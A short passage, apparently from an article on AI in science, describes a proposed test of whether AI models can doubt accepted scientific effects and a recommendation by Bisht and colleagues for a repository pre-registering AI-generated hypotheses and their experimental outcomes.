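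A direct test would have an AI choose which accepted effect to doubt, give a reason and predict the result before a laboratory ran the experiment. The experiment would need to be precise enough to rule out any effect that mattered. Bisht and colleagues recommend a central repository where researchers would register every AI-generated hypothesis in advance. If it also recorded which hypotheses people had asked for and how the experiments turned out, researchers could count how often models doubt accepted ideas without prompting, and how often those doubts are right.
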